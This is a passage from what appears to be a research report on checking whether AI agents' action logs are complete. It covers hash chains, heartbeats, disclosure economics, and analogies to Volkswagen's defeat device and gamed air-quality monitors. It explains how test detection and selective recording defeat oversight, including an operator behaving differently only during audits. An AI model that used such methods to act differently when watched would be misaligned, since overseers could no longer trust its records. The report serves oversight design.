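The agent's log in the last row has a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have deleted the entry for the fourth email and rebuilt the chain. A checkpoint from March would rule that out, but the entry could still be missing because the harness never wrote it or because a person sent the email from the same account. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email.

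Sealing would still make the gateway's log more useful as a check. If the firm had published its own log's hash in March, it could not have added a fourth entry later to match the gateway's log, so an auditor could still find the discrepancy.

### Numbers and heartbeats

Sequence numbers can expose some omissions without a second full record. Under the standard by Kelsey and colleagues, the signer numbers its messages and sends signed lists of their hashes. A reviewer who has the hash of message 42 but not the message knows that the message is missing. This reveals messages lost in transit or deleted later, but not events the signer never recorded, since those get no number. The standard also lets a program sign its own messages, so the signer may be the same program whose events are being logged.

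The numbers therefore have to come from something the operator doesn't control. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders outside the agents that number every event on a given channel, such as tool calls. If someone drops event 42 from the log, the arrival of event 43 reveals the gap and sets off an alarm. HANSARD is a design, not a working system. Even with the numbering outside the agents, an operator that runs the recorders could renumber the events before anyone else sees them.

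A gap in the numbers becomes visible only when a later event arrives, so if the firm drops the last few events of the day, there may be nothing to reveal the loss. A heartbeat, a message that a system sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, can help. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes one in CloudTrail, a service that logs activity in customers' cloud accounts. Every hour, CloudTrail delivers a signed digest that lists the hour's log files and includes the signature of the previous digest. It delivers an empty digest after an hour with no activity, so a quiet hour looks different from one with a missing digest.

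A customer can still switch the digests off. If they are off from 2 to 10 January, CloudTrail creates none for the logs delivered in that period, and the first new digest has no link to an earlier one. An auditor would see the break but could not tell from the digests what happened during it or why there was one. Mistakes in the storage settings can also stop delivery.

The CloudTrail heartbeat has some value as evidence because AWS, not the customer, produces it. An agent's own heartbeat is much weaker evidence. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents' status reports, warns that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats indefinitely. It recommends showing an agent's reports next to independent observations, so that contradictions are visible.

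### Which channels the record covers

Even perfect numbering covers only the channels that someone watches. If an outside mail provider numbers the firm's emails from 1 to 4, the firm can't hide any of them. But the agent could have pasted the client's file into a web form, and the email numbers would still run from 1 to 4.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a scheme where the services an agent uses issue receipts for its actions. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing or may have acted somewhere that doesn't issue them. The paper suggests regular heartbeat receipts from a designated group of services, but leaves the problem unsolved.

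Another option is to prevent an action from taking effect until the software has committed its log entry. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this completeness "by construction". Instructing the agent to log its own actions doesn't guarantee this, because a bug or a compromised operator could skip the entry. At the law firm, the mail server might refuse any email without proof of a log entry, much as a browser might refuse an unlogged certificate. This would work only for actions that had to pass through the mail server, and only if the firm couldn't switch the check off.

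### Declaring in advance what the log will contain

Auditors also need to know which records to expect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* that checking whether the available records are authentic doesn't tell them this. An email that was sent should have a delivery record, while one that the policy check permanently blocked should not. The auditor therefore needs a list, fixed beforehand, of the records that each course of events should produce, because a list compiled from the records received could not reveal a missing one. For the same reason, a missing delivery record doesn't prove that the email was blocked.

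Wu and colleagues also distinguish a failed search from a missing record. An auditor may not find the delivery record in the files they retrieved, but it might be in files they haven't checked. They can call the record missing only if they have good reason to think they checked everywhere it could be, and otherwise must answer "unknown".

Sardianos and colleagues want operators to seal and publish a declaration before an agent starts work. It would list the channels the operator records and those it knows it doesn't. An investigator could then tell a missing record from one the operator never committed to keeping.

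Such a declaration would help with the three law firms in the previous section, whose logs all lacked the blocked email for different reasons. The first firm's declaration could show that its harness never recorded blocked attempts. The other two firms filtered those attempts out, and they would have to explain why the attempts were missing if they had promised to record them. But a firm that writes its own declaration can promise to record so little that it keeps its promise even when its logs omit blocked attempts.

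## Why operators under-record and what silence tells a regulator

An operator may record little even if it has nothing to hide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves logging configuration to the organisations that deploy agents, so the same organisations decide how much to record and bear the burden of recording it.

### What recording costs and what it brings

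Storage and delay are the most predictable drawbacks of keeping records. An agent that reads whole case folders produces a lot of text to store, and writing each record slows the agent slightly.

Privacy is a more serious concern. Like OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) favours selective logging because logs may contain sensitive user data. At the law firm, a full log of emails would be a second copy of clients' files, which someone could steal or leak.

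A log can also help people who sue the operator. If the client whose bank details leaked takes the firm to court, the log may show the leak and other mistakes the client didn't know about.

Finally, knowing about a problem can create a duty to act on it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) cites a US rule under which a company investigating a new drug must report any animal test that suggests a significant risk to people. A company that never runs the test has nothing to report. Similarly, if the law firm logs blocked emails, someone may have to review them and warn the clients concerned.

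Recording also has benefits, most immediately for debugging. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) simulated organisations running AI models that they did not own. Without logs of inputs and outputs, the organisations never diagnosed a failure. They diagnosed 37% of failures with partial logs and 79% with complete ones. The rate of catastrophic failures also fell, from 6.2% without logs to 3.4% with complete logs. The data are synthetic, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the exact numbers.

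Logs can also protect an operator from false claims. If the outside lawyer wrongly accused the firm of sending another client's file, a record of the attachment's hash could settle the matter. Customers may also trust an operator more if someone can check its claims. Zhao and colleagues note that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. A firm with poor records may therefore be unable to get outside assurance.

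An operator pays for log storage every month, but a log is useful as a defence only if someone accuses the operator, which may never happen. Logs also benefit other people, such as a client who wants to know what happened to their bank details. An operator that considers only its own costs and benefits will tend to record less than these people would like.

### When leaving records out pays

A simple calculation shows when an operator would save money by leaving records out. Let:

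- c be the logging cost it saves
- v be the chance of a violation
- F be the fine for a violation
- q be the chance that a regulator finds the violation without logs
- g be the chance that a regulator finds the gap in the records
- G be the penalty for the gap

Suppose that logs always reveal a violation. An operator that keeps them pays c for logging and expects to pay vF in fines. One that omits them expects to pay vqF in fines and gG in gap penalties. Omission is cheaper when c + vF is greater than vqF + gG, which simplifies to:

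c + v(1 − q)F > gG

The left side is what the operator gains by omitting records, and the right side is what it expects to pay for the gap.

Suppose logging costs €20,000, the chance of a violation is 5%, the fine is €2 million, and a regulator without logs would find 10% of violations. The operator then gains €20,000 + 0.05 × 0.9 × €2,000,000 = €110,000 by omitting the records. If the regulator finds half of all gaps, the penalty for a gap must be at least €220,000 to cancel this gain. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time. All of these numbers are invented.

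| Change to the example | Gain from omission | Gap penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | €110,000 | €220,000 |
| The fine for a violation doubles to €4 million | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| The chance of a violation doubles to 10% | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| The regulator finds half of violations without logs | €70,000 | €140,000 |
| Logs save the operator €60,000 in debugging | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| The regulator finds only 10% of gaps | €110,000 | €1,100,000 |

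Raising the fine for violations gives operators more reason to leave records out, because a log that reveals a violation can then lead to a larger fine. A regulator that doubles this fine without raising the penalty for missing records could end up with fewer records. Better independent evidence has the opposite effect, since an operator gains less by hiding what the regulator would discover anyway.

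The logs' value for debugging also has a large effect. If using them for debugging saved the operator more than €110,000, the operator would keep them even with no gap penalty.

The formula treats the chance of a violation as fixed. If logs help an operator prevent violations, as the simulation suggests, omission is less attractive than these numbers imply. But an operator that has never estimated v or g may switch logging off to save €20,000 without considering fines.

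### Why silence might look like an admission

Suppose a regulator asks an operator for evidence that its agent followed the rules and the operator provides none. One line of economic theory suggests that the regulator should assume the worst, and that operators who expect this will disclose everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller stays silent, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller's best option is therefore to state the true number.

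The same reasoning applies to operators. Suppose each operator has evidence of how well its agent followed the rules, scored from 0 to 1, and operators are spread evenly over that range. The regulator treats each operator according to the score it expects that operator to have. If everyone stayed silent, the regulator would expect 0.5, so every operator above 0.5 would do better by disclosing its evidence. The average of those left would then be 0.25, so every operator above 0.25 would disclose too. This continues until every operator with a score above 0 has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling.

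In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed the same problem as a game of persuasion. In one example, a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator can withhold any data but can't misreport it. The firm discloses everything if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding.

Neither condition is safe to assume for agent logs. Handing over logs has a cost, if only because somebody must remove client data first. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Suppose disclosure costs an operator 0.1 on the scale above. Operators below 0.2 then stay silent. The silent operators average 0.1, so an operator at exactly 0.2 would get 0.1 whether it stayed silent or paid the cost to disclose.

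### When the operator may have no evidence

More importantly, a silent operator may have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

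To apply this to operators, let p be the share that have no evidence, and assume that their agents are as good on average as everyone else's, with a mean score of 0.5. Operators that do have evidence show it if their score is above some threshold T. The silent group then has two parts:

- operators with no evidence, a share p of all operators, with an average score of 1/2
- operators hiding a score below T, a share (1 − p)T of all operators, with an average score of T/2

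The average score of the silent group is therefore:

[p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

An operator whose score is exactly T must be indifferent between showing its evidence and staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If half of operators hold evidence, p is 0.5 and T is 0.707/1.707 = 0.414. If nine in ten do, p is 0.1 and T is 0.316/1.316 = 0.240. The total share of operators who stay silent is √p, and subtracting p, the share with no evidence, gives the share who are hiding evidence.

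| Operators that hold evidence | Operators stay silent below | Share of all operators that are silent | Share of silent operators hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

Silence is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something when few operators keep good logs, but it becomes strong evidence when nearly all do. This is a reason to make logging common, whatever any single log contains. But even when 99% of operators keep good logs, one silent operator in ten has nothing to hide, and a regulator who assumed the worst would treat that operator unfairly.

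Outside news can lead operators to release some of the evidence they have withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who independently learn something bad about a firm. Its managers may then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. A law firm might produce a log of the blocked email only after the outside lawyer complained, to show that its policy check had worked at first. The regulator could then reasonably ask why the firm had not mentioned the log before.

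Silence can also be reassuring if operators have a strong duty to report bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that faces lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news. They find that this threat leads the firm to disclose less good news, because its silence already suggests that nothing bad has happened. If operators had to report serious incidents and regularly lost lawsuits when they failed to, a month without reports would be mildly good news. Silence is reassuring only if operators know about their incidents, which again depends on their logs.

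### Choosing not to know

In practice, operators can choose whether to have evidence, though the discussion so far has treated this as a matter of chance. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines a seller's choice to test a product when testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers have no reason to believe a seller who claims not to have tested, because any seller could have tested and hidden a bad result. Sellers therefore test and disclose. If the law requires sellers to reveal every result they have, and they obey, buyers can infer from silence that there was no test. A seller with more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one may then prefer not to test.

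Polinsky and Shavell extend this to testing that costs money. They find that firms acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, because testing is less risky for a firm that can withhold a bad result.

The scores from the previous example show the size of this effect. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of operators hold evidence, so the regulator gives any silent operator, including one with no evidence, a score of 0.414. An operator with evidence can disclose a score above 0.414 and hide a lower one to receive 0.414 instead, which gives it an average of 0.586. Having evidence therefore raises an operator's average score by 0.17.

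Now suppose that operators must show any evidence they have. The regulator treats a silent operator as average, at 0.5. Operators that obtain evidence also average 0.5, so evidence is worth nothing and nobody would pay for it. (In Polinsky and Shavell's model it keeps some value, because a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust the price.)

Requiring operators to hand over whatever logs they have could lead them to keep fewer logs. Stricter enforcement may not help. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that can be fined if it is caught concealing what it knows. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the firm look for less information.

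Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can be better for society than mandatory disclosure, since firms look for more information and publish the good results. But firms withhold the bad results, which are the ones a regulator looking for violations needs. A better solution is to regulate the acquisition of information too. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government that could do this perfectly should also require disclosure. For agents, that would mean requiring operators to create certain records and hand them over.

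Such rules tend to cover only what they list. Under the US rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite, mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether its smoke is toxic. A minimum schema for agents, a list of events and fields that every log must contain, would have the same limitation.

Economists disagree about how far mandatory disclosure discourages useful investigation. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that people investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, reply that this result holds only if buyers and sellers start with the same information. Owners often know more about their assets even before they investigate, and a mandatory rule then no longer produces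 the ideal outcome. Operators are probably more like these owners. A law firm whose staff keep complaining about odd emails has good reason to suspect its agent, which makes it especially reluctant to look at the logs.

An operator can also choose to learn only a little. *Test Design* finds that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. An agent log can be similarly coarse. The entry for the law firm's delivered email recorded success but omitted the recipient and the attachment. Customers can see from such an entry that the agent works, but not whether it sent the right file to the right person.

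### How people interpret silence

In these models, whoever receives the silence draws the right conclusion from it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with an experiment. Senders had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and receivers then had to act. The researchers also asked both groups about their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders had withheld.

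Suppose, using the same scores, that a regulator trusts every silent operator to be average, at 0.5. Operators with evidence below 0.5 then stay silent. If half of operators hold evidence, the silent ones average 0.42, so the regulator is only slightly too generous. If nine in ten hold evidence, the silent ones average 0.30, and the mistake is much larger. A regulator who doesn't become more sceptical as logging spreads would therefore lose much of the benefit of that logging.

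Feedback is important for interpreting silence, so it is worrying that regulators seldom learn what a silent operator was holding back. Professional investigators may well be more suspicious than the players in an experiment, but they face the same lack of feedback. A regulator could create its own feedback by choosing some silent operators at random, investigating them thoroughly and comparing the results with what it had assumed.

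### How well the models fit agent logs

The models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye assume that whoever decides what to disclose has already seen the evidence. An operator usually chooses its logging settings before the agent runs, when nobody knows whether the records will help or hurt, so it can't choose to leave out only the runs that go badly. If a firm's log has never included email recipients, a regulator can therefore infer almost nothing about a particular email from their absence in its entry.

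A gap may reveal something about the firm, though. If, in the earlier calculation of when omission pays, a regulator finds half of all gaps and charges €200,000 for each one it finds, a firm that omits records expects to pay €100,000. If the firm's agent has a 1% chance of a violation, omitting records saves it only €38,000 before any penalty, so it keeps them. If the chance is 10%, omitting them saves €200,000, so it leaves them out. Neither firm knows what its agent will do, but the gap identifies the riskier firm. This inference is less reliable when logging costs vary, because a firm with a 1% risk and logging costs of €120,000 would also omit its records.

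Many gaps also involve no decision by the operator. A default setting may leave out the content of messages, or a harness may drop calls, as SWE-agent did. In Dye's model, these accidents have the same effect as a larger share of operators without evidence. They make it more plausible that a silent operator has nothing to show, which helps an operator that is hiding something avoid suspicion.

Dye's model fits better after the run, when the operator can read the log and decide whether to keep it or hand it over. The law firm looks much more suspicious if it deletes its email log the day after the complaint than if the log is deleted under a 30-day schedule set a year earlier. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need to know when the firm decided to delete the log.

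The assumption that evidence is truthful fits operator logs less well, because an operator writes its own log and a seal shows only that nobody has changed it since it was sealed. Milgrom's regulator must also be able to detect withholding, which requires knowing what records the operator has. As the previous section explained, that is hard to know without independent numbering or a list of expected records fixed beforehand.

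Regulators also have less freedom than Grossman's buyers, who can refuse to pay for an unlabelled box. If a regulator has to prove a violation before it can act, a silent operator may escape any consequence, however suspicious its silence is. Unravelling can then start only if the law lets the regulator draw a conclusion from missing records.

Regulators have an advantage with agent logs that they lack with product tests, because operators need the logs for their own work. A firm that recorded nothing would struggle to fix its agent. But engineers usually want recent logs, while litigants or regulators may want old ones. A firm could delete its detailed logs after a week and still keep most of their debugging value while removing most of the legal risk. Operators that want to limit what others can learn are therefore more likely to delete logs early than to stop logging.

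## Emissions tests and air-quality monitoring

Environmental regulators have long relied on measurements that the regulated party controls or can influence. Pollution is physical, unlike most of what an AI agent does, so researchers can sometimes measure it again and compare the results. These comparisons show how a monitoring record can mislead even when nobody has altered it.

### A car that recognised its test

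Before a carmaker can sell a model in the US or Europe, it must show that the exhaust stays within legal limits. In the test, the car follows a fixed speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it still while its wheels turn. One US profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. The profiles are public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this also lets manufacturers know exactly how their cars will be driven.

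Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out from engine software and technical documents how Volkswagen used this knowledge:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits. If they were, it put the car in test mode, with full emissions controls.
2. It then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had been moving. It compared these with pairs of curves, most of which closely followed a known test cycle.
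3. If the drive strayed outside every pair of curves, the software switched to normal mode and weakened the controls.
4. From 2009, Volkswagen added looser curves that covered more test cycles. The software ruled these out if the steering wheel turned more than 20 degrees from straight for about a second, which a car on a dynamometer has no need to do.

The software treated each drive as a test until something ruled that out, so a mistake would lower emissions on an ordinary drive rather than raise them during a test. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the parts supplier Bosch wrote this code and Volkswagen enabled it. Similarly, the maker of an AI harness might supply a logging switch that an operator then sets.

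The laboratory readings were accurate, and regulators could obtain them independently because they set the procedure and could run the test on their own instruments. The readings were still misleading because Volkswagen controlled the car, which ran differently whenever regulators were measuring it.

### What the road tests found

The fault came to light because West Virginia University measured the same models outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. According to the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019), the ICCT wanted to use diesel cars sold in the US to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible.

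For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down hills. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, against a US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
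| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except in the hills, where it was about 10 times the limit | No laboratory test |

The report didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens.

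The researchers' checks rule out some innocent explanations. When they ran the portable and laboratory instruments together on car B over the US test cycle, the portable ones gave a slightly lower NOx figure. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, and none of the cars showed a fault code. Thompson and colleagues still limited their conclusions to these three cars. Their measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. They submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to using a defeat device, the legal term for such software, until 3 September 2015.

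### Europe's answer and its limits

US regulators began looking for such software directly. In a letter to Volkswagen, California's air regulator, CARB (2015), said it had warned every manufacturer on 25 September 2015 that testing for defeat devices would begin immediately. By the time of the letter, further tests had found evidence of a device in Volkswagen's larger diesels.

Europe was planning road tests before the Volkswagen scandal broke. ICCT (2014), which covered 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, describes a working group that was adding real-driving tests to the approval process for new models. These tests became compulsory for new models in 2017. They defeat Volkswagen's method because traffic, hills and corners soon make the drive differ from every test curve stored in the car's software. The software then switches to normal mode while the instruments are still recording.

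A road test still samples only some conditions. Car C would have passed on most of its routes but failed badly in the hills. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on flat stretches under cruise control. A manufacturer that knows the permitted routes and temperatures could tune a car to pass under those too. Bernard, German and colleagues therefore propose systematic vehicle testing to reveal suspicious control strategies in *Catching Defeat Devices* (2019).

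Approval tests also reveal little about cars that have been in use for years. ICCT (2020) lists open questions about American cars, including how often people tamper with emissions controls, whether defects go unreported, and whether some defeat devices remain undiscovered.

Even a clear measurement may not settle whether a carmaker broke the law. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers argued that their software qualified for an exemption. ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) notes that Volkswagen and others disputed the European ban on defeat devices, even though it is worded almost identically to the American one.

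An operator could do something similar during an audit. The law firm might apply its strictest policy check only to emails from an auditor's test account. Even if the log of those emails were accurate, complete and sealed, the auditor could learn little from it about the firm's ordinary emails. The auditor would learn more by examining ordinary runs without the firm knowing in advance which ones would be chosen.

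### Clean air on schedule

Volkswagen's software had to detect when a test was taking place, but under one US air-quality programme anyone can look up the dates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air, but state and local governments run the monitors. To save money, the EPA lets many sites take samples only one day in six, on dates it publishes a year ahead. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money.

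Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

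The schedule makes most other explanations for such a small gap implausible. Because six and seven have no common factor, the monitored day falls equally often on every day of the week. Weather and traffic have no obvious six-day cycle. Adding controls for season, weekday, location and weather left the estimate unchanged.

Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one:

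- Sites with daily monitoring had no gap.
- Neither did more than 800 sites that mostly followed the one-in-six schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.
- At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on what had been monitored days and barely changed on the others.

The gap was also larger when counties had more to gain. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, and was almost zero when recent air had been clean. If ground-level pollution followed the same pattern, a 7% gap would mean the monitor understated the true average by about 5.5%, which could matter to a county near the limit.

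It is less clear who was responsible. Zou found that on monitored days, local governments were 10% more likely to issue pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants use only about 60% of their capacity, so they could move production to another day more easily than a power station that runs around the clock.

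Here the monitors measured air quality accurately on every scheduled day. An overseer that announced it would inspect an agent's logs for the first week of each quarter would have the same problem, possibly a larger one, because a law firm can postpone a risky batch of emails far more easily than a factory can postpone a week's production.

Zou doubts that random monitoring dates would be a practical remedy, because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. Local governments would also need some notice and might pass it on to polluters. More frequent monitoring looks more promising. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The US network has been moving to continuous monitors, but Zou calculated that at the current pace the change would take until 2035 for the finest particles.

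### Monitors that stop on bad days

A continuous monitor can still stop recording. In September 2013, a particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days. Three days after it stopped, officials closed two lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge as political retribution, which caused days of traffic jams. The EPA blamed the outage on an equipment malfunction. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether the monitor tended to stop when the authorities expected bad air. They do not claim to explain the 2013 outage.

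Local governments issue pollution alerts based on their own forecasts, so an alert shows that they expected high pollution. From 2007 to 2014, Jersey City had 21 separate alerts. The city's monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days, but around the day of an alert, that share fell by 28.6 percentage points, or about 33%.

With only 21 alerts, a few chance breakdowns could produce such a result. To test this, Mu and colleagues compared the seven days around each alert with days at least 11 days away, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time using 21 random dates in place of the alerts. The random dates produced a difference at least as large as the real one about 1.4% of the time.

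When researchers test many monitors, some will look suspicious by chance. Mu and colleagues tested 1,359 monitors, and a 5% threshold would be expected to flag about 68 even if every shutdown were innocent, but it flagged about 159. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Chance could still account for roughly four in ten of the flagged monitors, so a flag justifies investigating a monitor but doesn't prove wrongdoing. The researchers also applied a stricter correction for false discoveries and published the results for each monitor.

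Two further patterns suggest that the gaps were strategic. Flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, even though the test took no account of location. It flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia. Monitors were also more likely to be flagged in counties that already exceeded a federal limit. Statistical models using weather data couldn't predict when a monitor would miss a day, which makes it less likely that bad weather caused both the alerts and the breakdowns.

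EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. The researchers think this explanation doesn't fit, because the monitors then missed the peaks. Even if the officials are right about the motive, the records make the air look cleaner than it was.

Federal rules leave room for this. A monitor normally has to supply only 75% of its required samples each quarter, and regulators ignore the missing days. Suppose a county has 80 days at 12 micrograms per cubic metre and 10 days at 40. Its average is 15.1, just above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the monitor misses the 10 bad days, the average falls to 12, and the monitor has still recorded 89% of the quarter. (The real limit applies to a three-year average.)

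A rule that agent logs must be 95% complete would have the same weakness, because the operator could choose which 5% to leave out. An overseer needs to know which records are missing as well as how many. Mu and colleagues also suggest replacing missing values with estimates, a remedy that belongs with penalties for gaps.

### When a machine writes the number

Local officials in China reported their own cities' air pollution until the government began automating the monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher, which suggests that the earlier figures had been too low.

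The researchers applied a method called regression discontinuity to 654 stations in 123 cities, taking the switch dates from news reports. For each station, they estimated the trends in reported pollution before and after the switch, then measured the jump between the two on that day. Real pollution changes with the weather, the seasons and the economy, but a new monitoring system wouldn't make it jump permanently on the day the system starts. Cities also switched on different dates, so a single national event can't explain all the jumps.

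The satellite record supports their interpretation. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under several other measures of weather. Across the full sample, satellite readings showed no jump at the switch. A subsample showed a slight jump with alternative weather data, but it was too small to matter and far smaller than the change in the reported numbers.

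New equipment might also explain part of the rise, because it can give higher readings than old equipment even if nobody has cheated. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because its effect should be fairly similar everywhere, and the results varied widely. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) shows increases in more than 70% of cities, with statistically significant increases in 33.

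The false numbers seem to have led residents to protect themselves too little. After monitoring was automated, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and those for air filters by 28%.

Sealing the officials' reports against tampering would only have preserved the low numbers. It helped to have monitoring equipment do the recording instead of the officials. That arrangement can fail too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that after outside firms took over the monitoring stations, local governments began buying much more from the firms assigned to them. Similar doubts about whether outside checkers stay independent led to an audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

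### Using these checks on agent logs

Each study detected a fault by comparing two things. The table suggests what the equivalent comparison might be for the law firm's email agent.

| Study | What it compared | Possible version for the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Emissions in the laboratory and on the road | Emails sent during an audit and on ordinary days, using an outside mail provider's records |
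| Zou | Satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days | The mail provider's records for weeks the firm knew an auditor would inspect and for other weeks |
| Mu and colleagues | Missing days and pollution alerts | Gaps in the log and dates when the firm expected trouble |
| Greenstone and colleagues | Reported levels before and after automation | Reported policy violations before and after an outsider starts recording |

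The first two comparisons need a second measurement, which is harder to get for an agent's actions. A car's exhaust contains NOx whether or not anyone records it, and a satellite can detect particles without a city's cooperation. When an agent reads a client's file or copies a bank account number into a draft, it may leave no trace outside the firm's own systems. Emails and payments reach other parties, but evidence of them still depends on someone keeping a record.

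The other two comparisons could work with little or no outside measurement. Mu and colleagues needed to know when each monitor was supposed to record, when it didn't, and when the authorities expected pollution, but not how dirty the air was on the missing days. A regulator could similarly check whether an operator's logs tend to fail around complaints, inspections or risky software updates.

But this works only if missing records are visible. An air monitor has to report every day, so an empty day stands out. An agent has no fixed number of emails to send, so an email that the harness never logged leaves no visible gap. A heartbeat or an independent count of events could reveal some of these missing records.

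Telling a pattern from chance also takes many events. The law firm might receive one serious complaint a year, far too few for the method Mu and colleagues used on Jersey City's 21 alerts. A regulator could pool the logs of many operators, but a suspicious pattern across a hundred firms wouldn't establish whether a particular employee approved a particular email.

The before-and-after comparison can also mislead because a firm may become more careful once an outsider starts recording its agent, whereas air doesn't become cleaner when a machine starts measuring it. If the firm had been leaving out half its violations and then halved the real number when recording began, the reported number would stay the same, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the old log had been complete.

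## Financial accounts, trading records and tax

Financial auditors cannot measure a company's debts directly, the way researchers could remeasure a car's exhaust on the road. The evidence for a debt is mostly paperwork, and the company holds most of it. Auditors therefore look for copies that other people hold. Their methods are the closest existing model for checking an agent's log against outside records.

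### Testing in two directions

The international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes between occurrence and completeness in a company's books. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events happened and belong to the company, while completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

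To test occurrence, auditors pick a sale recorded in the books and look for the order, the delivery note and the customer's payment. To test completeness, they start with something outside the books, such as a delivery note, and look for the matching entry. Auditors can't find a missing entry by starting from the books, because they can only pick entries that were recorded.

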